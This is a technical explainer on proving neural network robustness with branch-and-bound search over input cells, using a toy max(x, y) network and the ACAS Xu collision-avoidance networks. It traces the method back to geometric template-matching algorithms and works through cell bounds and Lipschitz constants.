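# Branch-and-bound search over input cells for proving neural network robustness

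## What it means to prove a network safe over a region of inputs

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. The difference matters where a single bad output could be dangerous, as in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, and where an adversary may search for one, as with image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can fool. Branch and bound, one of the standard methods, divides the set of inputs into boxes, computes for each box a limit on how badly the network can behave there, and keeps dividing the boxes for which the limit is inconclusive. Before such a search can prove anything, someone has to specify the network, the set of inputs and what counts as acceptable behavior.

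### The networks

A feedforward network computes its output in layers, each of which multiplies the list of numbers v from the layer before by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, the biases. In a ReLU network, each hidden layer then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to every entry, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A hidden layer therefore outputs max(0, Wv + b). The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, which is on when the number entering its ReLU is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear function. The network's graph therefore consists of flat pieces, and verification is hard because there can be so many of them.

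The running example is a very small network from *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026). It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(y − x), and its output is their sum. Since x is never negative, the first neuron always outputs x. The second outputs y − x when y is larger than x and 0 otherwise, so the network computes max(x, y). The property to prove is that the output stays below 1.2, which is looser than Hjort and Rezine's requirement that it lie between 0 and 1. A person can easily see that the property holds with 0.2 to spare, because the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1. A program has to establish it by calculation from the weights, which takes more effort than one would expect, even for a network this small.

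The second example is a real system. ACAS Xu, the unmanned version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, tells a drone which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its original design looks up the answer in a score table that is too large for current avionics hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how engineers trained networks to approximate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes more than 2 gigabytes and the networks less than 3 megabytes. It uses an early prototype of those networks as its test case for verification, and researchers still use that prototype as a benchmark.

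The prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) and the previous advice (five values). Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. All the networks have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (hold course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The best advice is the one with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest.

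### The region and the margin

The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each input. For an image classifier, the box has half-width ε (epsilon) around one image, so it contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. For a controller, the box is a range of sensor readings. One of the ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues checked covers an approaching intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. The intruder's heading is nearly opposite to the drone's, and both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more.

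The margin is a single number that is positive exactly when the output is safe. For the classifier, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. In the head-on encounter, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", so the margin is the score of that advice minus the lowest of the other four scores. For the running example, the margin is 1.2 − max(x, y), which has a minimum of 0.2, reached wherever x or y equals 1. A counterexample is an input in the region whose margin is zero or negative.

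Nearly all properties fit this form. The classifier's correct class must score better than every other class, which is an "and" of several inequalities, so the margin is the minimum of the differences. For the drone, at least one of four alternatives must score better than "clear of conflict", which is an "or", so the margin is the maximum. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to add any such combination of linear inequalities to the network as a few extra layers, so that the network outputs the margin itself. A verifier then needs only the sign of the smallest margin in the region, not its exact value.

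Proving a network "safe" means proving only the property that was specified. A proof about the 45 networks concerns single pieces of advice, whereas a collision depends on a long sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed an approximation of that whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They found the prototype unsafe even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that only flies straight.

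### Why testing does not settle it

The obvious first step is to look for a counterexample. Attack programs commonly use projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the region and repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that lowers the margin, moving back inside if a step leaves the region. They repeat this from many starting points. A counterexample proves that the network is unsafe over the region, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. Failing to find one does not prove the network safe, because the descent may have stopped at a local minimum when the margin is lower elsewhere.

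For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks, with between 10 and 75 inputs, to misclassify certain chosen points but classify the inputs around them correctly. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a suite of other attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where they measured it, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs, inside regions of half-width 0.5 and 0.2. Because these networks were trained to hide counterexamples, the figures don't measure how often ordinary training produces hidden ones. They do show that a long and competent search can fail to find a counterexample in an unsafe region.

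Passing every test on a dense grid does not prove the property either. The max(x, y) network passes at every point of a grid with spacing 0.01, which makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 tests. Suppose we add three hidden neurons, ReLU(x − 0.5), ReLU(x − 0.505) and ReLU(x − 0.51), with output weights 200, −400 and 200. They change the output only when x is between 0.5 and 0.51, where they add a spike that reaches a height of 1 at x = 0.505. The output there is now at least 1.505. The altered network agrees with the original at all 10,201 grid points but violates the property between them. A narrower spike would fit between the points of a finer grid. Katz and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier certification exercise that ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, since the inputs form a continuum and faults can lie between the samples. For images, even a coarse grid has too many points to test.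 With only two values per pixel, there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible images of 784 pixels.

Checking a grid of points could work if we knew a limit on how fast the margin can fall between neighbouring points. The spike has a slope of 200, so a proof that no slope in the network exceeds 2 would have ruled it out. Such a limit on how much a function's value can change per unit of change in its input is called a Lipschitz constant. It is one of several ways to make a statement about all the points of a box at once, which every proof over a continuous region must do.

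### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe region safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "safe" or "unsafe", though the exact conditions depend on the method. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. People want a sound verifier that rarely answers "unknown". The verifier α,β-CROWN, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents to control engineers, can answer "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". In practice, a time limit makes any verifier incomplete. Zhou and colleagues allowed 100 seconds per problem and counted unfinished problems as neither proved nor refuted.

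Both words describe an algorithm, and the code may not implement it correctly. The planted counterexamples tested for this, because a verifier that answers "safe" on one of those regions must contain a bug. Three established verifiers gave that answer. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a software library that silently assumed a particular setting for average pooling layers. On one network with such a layer, one of α,β-CROWN's two modes declared all nine unsafe regions safe. The developers have since fixed the library. The field's annual competition has also adopted the idea. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a benchmark in which every region contains a counterexample.

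### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks, which means deciding whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every other problem in NP.

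The argument converts 3-SAT problems into networks. A 3-SAT problem lists clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, and asks for an assignment that meets at least one condition in every clause. Katz and colleagues give each variable an input, 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where each q is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The expression equals 1 if any condition holds and 0 otherwise. Summing over the clauses counts the satisfied ones, so an input that makes the sum equal the number of clauses solves the 3-SAT problem. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 need extra care, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a flaw there and another in the step that places the verification problem in NP, which requires a counterexample short enough to write down. They repaired both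 flaws, so the theorem stands, and showed that the verification problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

That result is about finding counterexamples. Proving safety is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any region that contains an open set, so choosing a convenient box does not avoid this hardness.

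The theorem implies that no exact verifier is quick on all networks unless every problem in NP has a quick solution (P = NP), which is an open question. It does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The proof uses networks built to encode puzzles, unlike the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, works partly by assuming that chosen neurons are on or off. It proved the head-on property for all 42 networks tested, using 52,080 such assumptions in total. Trying every on-off combination of 300 neurons would require checking up to 2^300, or about 10^90, cases for each network.

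Adding a little noise to the weights of a hard network is not guaranteed to make it easy to verify, because the hardness does not always depend on weights that line up exactly. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, some networks stay hard on average after random noise is added to every weight. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

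To judge a given network, it is more useful to know how the difficulty grows with the network's shape. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) consider the simple method of listing all the flat pieces. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, there can be on the order of n^(h·d) pieces. If the number of inputs and layers is fixed, that is a fixed power of n, which counts as "quick" in the technical sense. For ACAS Xu it is 50^30, or about 10^51. They also prove, again under a standard assumption, that no method does essentially better in the worst case. The number of inputs and the depth are both in the exponent, and both will cause trouble for the search over cells.

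### Branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues credit branch and bound to Land and Doig, who published it in 1960. Some image-matching programs of the 1990s used it to search the possible positions of an object in a picture.

Branch-and-bound search starts with the whole region as one cell and computes a cell bound, a number no larger than the smallest margin in the cell. If the bound is positive, the cell cannot contain a counterexample, so the search prunes it. Otherwise, the search computes the margin at one or two points in the cell. If it finds a margin of zero or less, it stops and returns "unsafe". If not, it splits the cell into smaller cells and repeats these steps on each. When no cells remain, the region is safe.

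## How cell search finds an object in an image

Template matching means finding where a known shape appears in an image. Many programs do this by matching edges, the lines along which brightness changes sharply, because edges mostly stay in place when the lighting changes. The template is a list of edge points from an image of the object, and the program extracts a second, longer list from the image it searches. A pose places the template somewhere on the searched image. To score a pose, the program measures the distance from each template point to the nearest edge point in that image and averages these distances. An average near zero indicates a good match.

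Huttenlocher, Rucklidge and Klanderman (1992), in *Comparing Images Using the Hausdorff Distance Under Translation*, preferred distances to counts of exact overlaps because distances tolerate small errors in where the edges lie. A perfect template placed one pixel off may overlap hardly any edges, but its average distance to the nearest edge point is at most 1 pixel. A table called a distance transform stores the distance from every pixel to the nearest edge point, so scoring a pose takes only one lookup per template point.

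Even so, there are too many poses to try them all. A 640 by 480 pixel image allows 307,200 whole-pixel translations. If the object can also rotate in one-degree steps and vary in size over 50 steps, there are about 5.5 billion poses, and the best one may lie between the steps.

### Bounding every pose in a cell

Branch and bound over cells, or cell search for short, avoids trying the poses one by one. A cell's coordinates are now the horizontal and vertical shifts and, where they vary, the rotation and scale. The search bounds the average distance instead of the margin, and it prunes a cell when the lower bound exceeds the largest average that still counts as a match.

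The classic bound starts from the pose at the cell's centre. Let D(p) be the distance from a point p to the nearest edge point of the image. Suppose the template point moves from p to q, and let e be the edge point nearest to q. By the triangle inequality, the distance from p to e is at most the distance from p to q plus D(q). Since D(p) is no greater than the distance from p to e, it is at most D(q) plus the distance moved. D therefore cannot fall by more than the point moves, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

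Now suppose that the centre pose puts a template point at p, and that no pose in the cell puts it more than δ away from p. At every pose in the cell, that point is at least D(p) − δ from the nearest edge. It is also at least 0 away, since distances are never negative. Averaging over the template points gives

cell bound = average of max(0, D(p) − δ).

Suppose a cell of translations is 16 pixels wide in each direction and the template has three points. The corners of the cell are the poses farthest from its centre, 8 pixels away in each direction, so δ = 8√2, or about 11.3 pixels. At the centre pose, the three points are 20, 25 and 14 pixels from the nearest edges. Elsewhere in the cell they are at least 8.7, 13.7 and 2.7 pixels away, an average of about 8.4. If a match requires an average of 5 or less, the search can prune the cell, ruling out some 256 whole-pixel translations and every position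 between them with three lookups and a subtraction.

Stopping the subtraction at zero for each point separately can allow pruning when subtracting from the average would not. For example, centre distances of 40, 2 and 2 have an average of 14.7, and subtracting 11.3 from that leaves 3.4, which is too little to prune. Subtracting 11.3 from each distance first gives lower bounds of 28.7, 0 and 0, and their average of 9.6 is enough.

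The movement term shrinks with the cell, from 5.7 pixels for a cell 8 pixels wide to 2.8 for one 4 pixels wide and 1.4 for one 2 pixels wide. With a threshold of 5, the search can always prune a 16-pixel cell if its average centre distance is above 16.3, and a 2-pixel cell if it is above 6.4. The search therefore discards empty parts of the image in large pieces and makes its smallest cells around poses that nearly match.

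The bound is usually lower than the true minimum because it is calculated as if each template point could move towards its own nearest edge. A translation moves all the points in the same direction, so a shift that brings one closer to an edge may take another farther away. A loose bound never makes the search miss a match, but it does make the search divide cells that a tighter bound would have let it prune.

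### Adding rotation

When the pose includes rotation, δ differs from point to point. Turning the template by an angle φ moves a point at distance r from the centre of rotation by 2r·sin(φ/2), the straight-line distance between its old and new positions. By the triangle inequality again, the point's total movement is at most the translation term plus this rotation term.

Suppose the three points in the example are 20, 60 and 100 pixels from the centre of rotation, and the cell now also covers 5 degrees of rotation either way. Rotation adds up to 1.7, 5.2 and 8.7 pixels of movement, so the values of δ become 13.1, 16.5 and 20.0. The distances are now at least 6.9, 8.5 and 0, and the bound falls from 8.4 to 5.1, which is only just enough to prune the cell. If the cell covers 10 degrees either way, the bound is 2.8 and the search has to divide the cell. A change of scale adds another term to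 δ. For example, enlarging the template by 5% moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 5 pixels. Each coordinate of the pose therefore loosens the bound and adds a dimension along which the search may have to divide cells.

### Different scores for the same search

Breuel presented an early version of this search, called RAST (recognition by adaptive subdivision of transformation space), in his doctoral thesis, *Geometric Aspects of Visual Object Recognition* (Breuel, 1992). His score is the number of template points that land within a fixed error of some image point. Higher scores are better, so the search computes an upper limit on the score in each cell and prunes the cell if that limit is too low. Each pairing of a template point with an image point is possible only for certain poses, which form a solid with flat faces in the four-dimensional space of translation, rotation and scale.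 The upper limit is the number of template points with at least one such solid touching the cell. In one of his test images, the program had to find a template of 20 line segments among 600, with half of the template missing.

The thesis also describes the worst case, in which the running time grows exponentially. This can happen when two of the solids pass very close to each other without meeting, because the search then needs many tiny cells to show that no pose lies in both. Breuel argued that this is rare, and that in practice a program can limit how often it divides a cell.

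Huttenlocher and Rucklidge (1993) used a different score, the Hausdorff distance, in *A Multi-Resolution Technique for Comparing Images Using the Hausdorff Distance*. The Hausdorff distance from a template to an image is the largest distance from any template point to its nearest image point, and the full version also measures from the image to the template. They searched over translation and separate horizontal and vertical scales, ruling out whole cells while guaranteeing that they missed no match. By 1997, Rucklidge had extended the search to affine poses, which also allow rotation and shear and have six coordinates.

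A single stray point can ruin a score that depends on the largest distance. This is a serious problem for satellite images, where clouds may hide part of the scene. Mount, Netanyahu and Le Moigne (1999), in *Efficient algorithms for robust feature matching*, therefore used the partial Hausdorff distance, which sorts the template points' distances and takes, for example, the median. The score then stays the same even if nearly half of the points have no counterpart. For each template point, their program computes a rectangle containing every position the cell's poses can give it. The distance from this rectangle to the nearest image point is a lower limit on that point's distance, and the median of these limits is the cell bound.

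A rectangle can give a better bound than a circle of radius δ. In the 16-pixel translation cell, if the only nearby edge point is 20 pixels directly to the right of a template point, the rectangle extends 8 pixels towards it and leaves a gap of 12 pixels. The circle extends 11.3 pixels in every direction and leaves a gap of 8.7 pixels.

Mount and colleagues say the main drawback of cell search is its running time. With the median as the score, a cell's bound stays at zero until about half of its rectangles contain no image point, so the cells must become small before any pruning starts. Affine poses have six coordinates, so halving the size of the largest rectangle can take six cuts, which produce up to 64 cells. To speed up the search, they added a step that guesses poses by aligning a few template points with the image points in their rectangles. If repeated guesses in a cell score badly,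 the program discards the cell. This is much faster, but it finds a nearly optimal match with high probability rather than with certainty.

*Maximum-likelihood image matching* (Olson, 2002) replaces distances with probabilities and searches for the pose that best explains the image statistically. The method works for grey-level images as well as for edges. For edge points, the classic bound needs only a small change to work with a likelihood score. One common version gives a template point at distance x from the nearest edge a score of max(0, 1 − x²/ε²), where ε is the distance beyond which the score is 0. The score falls as x grows, so replacing x with max(0, x − δ) gives an upper limit, where δ is the farthest the point can move within the cell. When ε is 10, a point 14 pixels from an edge scores 0. If it can move 11.3 pixels within the cell, its distance could be as low as 2.7, so its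 upper limit is 0.93.

### Breuel's algorithm and why it never loses the best match

Breuel's *Implementation techniques for geometric branch-and-bound matching methods* (2003) put these methods into a common framework. In its main example, the score Q of a pose is again the number of template points within an error ε of an image point. To bound the score over a cell, the program counts the template points that the centre pose brings within a larger error, ε + δ, of an image point. This count includes every template point that any pose in the cell brings within ε, so no pose in the cell can score higher than the count.

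The program keeps its cells in a priority queue, a list from which it always removes the entry with the highest priority. The priority is the cell's bound. The search runs as follows:

1. Put the cell of all poses into the queue.
2. Remove the cell with the highest bound. If several are equal, take the one with the fewest cuts behind it.
3. Compute the score of one pose in the cell, usually its centre. If the score equals the cell's bound, return that pose and stop.
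4. Otherwise, cut the cell in half along its longest side, compute a bound for each half, put both halves into the queue and go back to step 2.

Cells with low bounds stay in the queue and the search ends before it reaches them, so this version does not need an explicit pruning step.

Breuel's proof that the answer is the best possible has two parts. The first shows that the queue always holds a cell containing a best pose until the search stops. This is true at the start, when the only cell contains every pose. When the search removes a cell containing a best pose and cuts it in half, one of the halves contains that pose, and both go back into the queue. Cutting any other cell leaves the one with the best pose in the queue.

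The second part of the proof shows that the program stops at a best match. Suppose it removes a cell with a bound of 10 and finds that the cell's centre pose matches 10 template points. No other pose in that cell can match more than 10. The program always removes the cell with the highest bound, so every cell still in the queue has a bound of 10 or less, and no pose in those cells can match more than 10 either. The centre pose is therefore a best match. The proof requires only that the halves cover the whole cell and that the bounds are true, so it doesn't depend on images or on how tight the bounds are.

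The search eventually stops if the bound of a cell containing a single pose equals that pose's score. A computer can represent only finitely many poses, so repeated cutting must eventually reach single ones. In practice, programs stop cutting at a chosen smallest cell size, and the result is the best pose to within that tolerance.

Breuel tested the search on random problems. Each template had 20 points, 10 of which appeared in the image, rotated and shifted at random, with each point then displaced by less than 5 pixels. The image was 512 pixels on a side and also contained between 10 and 160 unrelated points. At first, the number of cells doubled with each round of cuts, because almost none were small enough to prune. Most of the cells the program divided were already the result of 12 to 20 cuts. Twelve rounds of cuts, split equally among the three coordinates, can produce 4,096 cells,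 each 32 pixels wide and covering 22.5 degrees of rotation. In larger cells, almost every template point can reach some image point, so the bound rules out few of them.

Much of the work in each cell is finding which image points each template point can reach. Breuel's program keeps a list of the pairs of template and image points that are still possible. When it splits a cell, it passes the list to both halves, since a pair that is impossible in a cell is also impossible in its halves. On edges from photographs of household objects and toys, this was on average about 3.7 times faster than the approach of Mount and colleagues, which looks up neighbours in a prebuilt search structure.

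Always taking the cell with the highest bound is called best-first search. It can use a lot of memory, because the queue fills up with cells that the program may never look at again. Depth-first search instead takes the most finely divided cell, so it works down one part of the space before starting another. The first match it finds may not be the best, so it records the best score so far, discards any cell whose bound is no higher, and continues until the queue is empty. In *A Comparison of Search Strategies for Geometric Branch and Bound Algorithms*, Breuel found that depth-first search used between 1/50 and 1/200 as much memory as best-first search and took only a little longer. The extra time became proportionally smaller as the problems grew. He had chosen depth-first search in 1992 to save memory, when a typical workstation had between 4 and 16 megabytes.

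### Coarse-to-fine searches that can miss the match

Many other matching programs also start with a coarse search and then refine it. A common method shrinks the image and the template, finds the best pose at low resolution, and searches at full resolution only around that pose. This is fast, but it can miss the object because a score at low resolution generally does not bound the scores at full resolution.

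A search that scores each cell by its centre can fail in the same way. Suppose cell A has an average distance of 9 at its centre and no average below 6 anywhere, while cell B has an average of 12 at its centre and a match, with an average of 2, near one corner. A program that keeps only the cell with the lower average at its centre keeps A and misses the match. If both cells are 16 pixels wide, the classic bound cannot rule out an average below 5 in either, so cell search divides both and eventually finds the match in B.

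Breuel raised a related objection to the Hough transform. In this older method, each pairing of a template point with an image point adds votes for the poses that would explain it, and the program counts the votes in coarse bins. The region of poses that explain many pairings can be very small, so coarse sampling can miss it.

A coarse-to-fine search keeps its guarantee if the coarse scores are bounds on the finer ones. Wolcott and Eustice (2015) used such bounds to locate vehicles by comparing laser measurements with a map. They prepared coarser versions of the map in which each value is an upper bound on the finer values it covers. Their search then finds the best position in the range the user specifies.

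### Bounds from interval arithmetic

Researchers had to derive a new bound by hand for each kind of pose and each score. Breuel (2002), in *On the Use of Interval Arithmetic in Geometric Branch and Bound Algorithms*, tested a way to produce the bounds automatically. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. If a program that computes the score of one pose receives a cell's ranges instead of the pose's coordinates, it computes a range that contains the score of every pose in the cell. The upper end of that range is the cell bound. The same idea gives the interval bounds for neural networks.

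The range can be wider than necessary because interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of the same quantity as independent. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. In matching, the rotation angle α appears twice in the formula for a rotated point's horizontal position, x·cos α − y·sin α. For the point (70, 70) and an angle within 5 degrees of zero, interval arithmetic gives a range from 63.6 to 76.1, while the true range is from 63.6 to 75.8. The extra width is small here because the calculation is short and the angle varies little.

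Breuel compared interval bounds with hand-derived ones on 200 random problems of the kind described above, with between 50 and 200 unrelated points in the image. Both versions gave identical results on every problem. The interval version took about 3.5 times as long on average. With 200 unrelated points, it took 20 seconds, compared with 6.1 for the hand-derived version. Part of the difference came from rounding each range outwards so that rounding errors cannot make a bound false. Without this rounding, the interval version took about 1.7 times as long as the hand-derived one. This is a modest slowdown for a method that never requires deriving a bound by hand, though the calculations in these tests had only a few steps.

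### Searching over windows instead of poses

*Beyond Sliding Windows* (Lampert, Blaschko and Hofmann, 2008) applied cell search to a machine-learned score. Its method, Efficient Subwindow Search, looks for the rectangular window of a photograph that best fits a category such as "cat". The usual approach, a sliding window, evaluates a classifier on one window after another. A picture of only 320 by 240 pixels contains more than a billion windows, so programs typically try a few sizes on a coarse grid. Lampert and colleagues point out that this works only if the score changes slowly from one window to the next, whereas the score of a classifier that locates objects precisely should drop sharply away from the right window.

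In the simplest version, the program sorts small patches of the picture into 1,000 types, and the trained classifier gives each type a weight. The weight is positive if patches of that type count in favour of a cat and negative if they count against one. A window's score is the sum of the weights of the patches inside it, plus a constant.

A window has four coordinates: its top, bottom, left and right edges. A cell gives a range for each coordinate. The largest window in the cell has every edge as far out as its range allows, and the smallest has every edge as far in as possible. The smallest window may be empty. The bound is the sum of the positive weights in the largest window and the negative weights in the smallest.

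No window in the cell can score higher than this bound. Each one lies inside the largest window, so its positive weights cannot add up to more than the positive weights there. Each one also contains the smallest window, so it includes at least the negative weights there. Suppose the largest window contains patches with weights 3, 2, 1, −4 and −2, and the smallest contains only those with weights 2 and −4. The bound is 3 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 2. A window reaches that score only if it contains all three positive patches and does not contain the one with weight −2. When the cell has shrunk to a single window, the largest and smallest windows are the same, so the bound equals that window's score.

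Sorting the weights by sign gives a true bound even though the score has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps whenever the edge of a window crosses a patch. With a table of running totals, the program can add up the weights in any rectangle in a few steps, so bounding a cell takes the same time no matter how many windows it contains.

For photographs mostly between 500 by 333 and 640 by 480 pixels, an exhaustive search would have needed over 10 billion classifier evaluations per image. Efficient Subwindow Search computed fewer than 20,000 bounds on average and took less than 40 milliseconds. *Efficient Subwindow Search* (Lampert, Blaschko and Hofmann, 2009), the longer version of the work, also covers a score that counts the patches of each type, converts the counts to proportions, and compares them with those of a training example. It bounds each step using the limits from the step before,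 and reports that such chained bounds are generally looser than direct ones and that the search typically takes more iterations.

The search is guaranteed to find a window with the highest score, but that window may not match the object's location. In tests on photographs known to contain a cat, Lampert and colleagues counted a window as correct if it overlapped the cat's true bounding box by at least half. About 55% of the windows were correct. For dogs, 47% were. An exhaustive search would have returned windows with the same scores, so a better search could not have corrected these errors.

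## The same search over a network's inputs

If cell search finds no object, it has proved that no pose in the searched range is a match. A safety proof for a network has the same form, because it shows that no input in a region is a counterexample. We can use the same search to prove safety by replacing its terms as follows.

| Image matching | Network verification |
|---|---|
| Pose | Input |
| Range of poses | Region of inputs |
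| Average distance to the nearest edges | Margin |
| Largest average that counts as a match | Zero |
| Match | Counterexample |
| Bound above the threshold: no match in this cell | Bound above zero: every input in this cell is safe |
| The object is not in the image | The network is safe over the region |

In the earlier matching example, a pose counted as a match if its average distance was 5 pixels or less. Subtracting 5 from every average moves that threshold to zero, the same threshold used for counterexamples, which are inputs with a margin of zero or less. The bound for the 16-pixel cell drops from 8.4 to 3.4, and the search prunes the cell because 3.4 is positive.

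A matching program prunes a cell when the lower bound on the distance is too large for a match. A network verifier prunes a cell when the lower bound on the margin is positive, because every input in the cell then has a positive margin and the cell is proved safe. The pruned cells are therefore parts of the verifier's proof, whereas a matching program only discards them to narrow its search for the object.

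### The algorithm for networks

Li and colleagues give the search as a short loop in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN. With the test for counterexamples added, it runs as follows:

1. Put the whole region on a stack, a list from which the program takes the newest entries first.
2. If the stack is empty, return "safe". Otherwise, take a batch of cells from it.
3. Compute a bound for each cell in the batch, and discard the cells with positive bounds.
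4. Look for a counterexample in each remaining cell, for instance by computing the margin at its centre. If an input has a margin of zero or less, return that input and "unsafe".
5. Cut each remaining cell in two, put both halves on the stack and go back to step 2.

The first part of Breuel's proof applies here almost unchanged. At the start of each round, every counterexample in the region lies in some cell on the stack, because step 3 discards only cells that contain no counterexample and the two halves in step 5 together cover the cell they came from. So if the stack is empty, the region contains no counterexamples.

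Before cutting the input region into cells, α,β-CROWN tries two steps that need less computation. It runs projected gradient descent from a large batch of starting points to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a bound for the whole region as a single cell, and it starts cutting only if that bound is inconclusive. During the loop, it repeats the gradient descent search inside individual cells, where a counterexample may be easier to find because there is less space to search. Breuel's matching program took one cell at a time from its queue, whereas α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor.

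Some properties require at least one of several inequalities to hold. In the head-on encounter for ACAS Xu, at least one of the four turns must score better than "clear of conflict". α,β-CROWN bounds the four score differences separately and discards a cell if any one is positive throughout it. If a left turn scores better in one part of the cell and a right turn in another, no single bound is positive, and the search has to split the cell even though it is safe. When a property requires several inequalities to hold together, the program puts each one on the stack as a separate problem.

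Wang, Pei and colleagues had already used this kind of search in ReluVal, an early verifier that cuts the input region into cells (*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, 2018). By default, ReluVal tests the midpoint of each undecided cell. Users can also set it to keep cutting after it finds a counterexample, which separates the safe parts of the region from the unsafe ones. Matching programs have a similar option to return the n best matches instead of only the best one.

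### What changes when the search is a proof

Once a matching program has found a pose with an average distance of 2, it can discard every cell with a bound of 2 or more, even if the threshold for a match is 5. A verifier's pruning threshold is fixed at zero from the start, so testing a safe input in one cell does not help eliminate another. Bunel and colleagues point out that their general algorithm, which finds the smallest margin, becomes a verifier if the best value found so far starts at zero instead of infinity.

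For a safe network, the search therefore has to clear every cell. As long as each cut depends only on the cell being cut, the search clears the same cells whatever order it takes them in, so the order matters only when there is a counterexample to find. This may be why several of the early verifiers that Bunel and colleagues reviewed, including ReluVal, had no particular strategy for choosing the next cell.

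The number of coordinates is a bigger change. Poses in the matching programs have two to six coordinates. The ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs, are within that range, but an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Halving a cell once along every coordinate produces 4 cells for translations, 32 for ACAS Xu and 2^784 for the small image. Cutting the input region is therefore practical only when few inputs vary, or when the bounds are good enough that the search rarely has to cut.

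Bounds are easier to derive for networks than they were for matching, where deriving them by hand was error-prone. For example, the bound in Breuel's earlier program for finding lines needed an extra circular arc, which he noticed only after extensive testing. With interval arithmetic, he only had to write the score of a single pose, and the compiler produced the code for the bound.

Network verifiers do the same on a larger scale. α,β-CROWN represents a network as a computation graph, which lists elementary steps such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs and records which results feed into which steps. For each kind of step, it has a rule that converts bounds on the step's inputs into bounds on its output. By applying these rules in sequence, it can bound any network built from those steps without anyone having to derive a new bound for that network. It can also bound larger expressions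 that combine a network with, say, the equations of motion of the vehicle it controls.

### The centre bound for a network

The classic matching bound takes the distance at the centre of a cell and subtracts the most that it can change within the cell. For a network, the corresponding bound is

cell bound = margin at the centre − L × r,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin and r is the farthest that any input in the cell lies from the centre. If we measure distance by the coordinate that changes most, r is half the longest side of the cell.

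In matching, the constant was 1 for every image, but a network's constant depends on its weights and must be computed. The simplest way is to bound how much each layer can magnify a change and multiply the bounds. If no entry going into a layer changes by more than t, an entry coming out changes by at most t times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The layer's bound is therefore the largest such sum, which is a norm of its weight matrix. A ReLU never makes a change larger, so it can be left out of the product.

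In the max(x, y) network, the first hidden neuron has weights 1 and 0, and the second has weights −1 and 1. The absolute values of their weights sum to 1 and 2, so the layer's limit is 2. The output weights are 1 and 1, so the output layer's limit is also 2, and the product of the two limits is 4. The true constant is 1, because max(x, y) cannot change by more than the larger of the changes in x and y.

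The product of the norms is too large because it combines the worst cases of every layer and ignores cancellation between neurons. The second neuron, y − x when it is on, changes by 2t only if x and y move in opposite directions. If x falls by t and y rises by t, the second neuron rises by 2t, but the first falls by t and cancels half of that rise, so the output rises by only t.

The larger constant already weakens the first bound, which covers the whole unit square. At the centre of the square the output is 0.5, and no input in the square is more than 0.5 away. With a constant of 4, the bound allows an output as high as 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5. The lower bound on the margin is then 1.2 − 2.5 = −1.3, which is too low to prove robustness. With the true constant, the output is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.2, which completes the proof without cutting the square.

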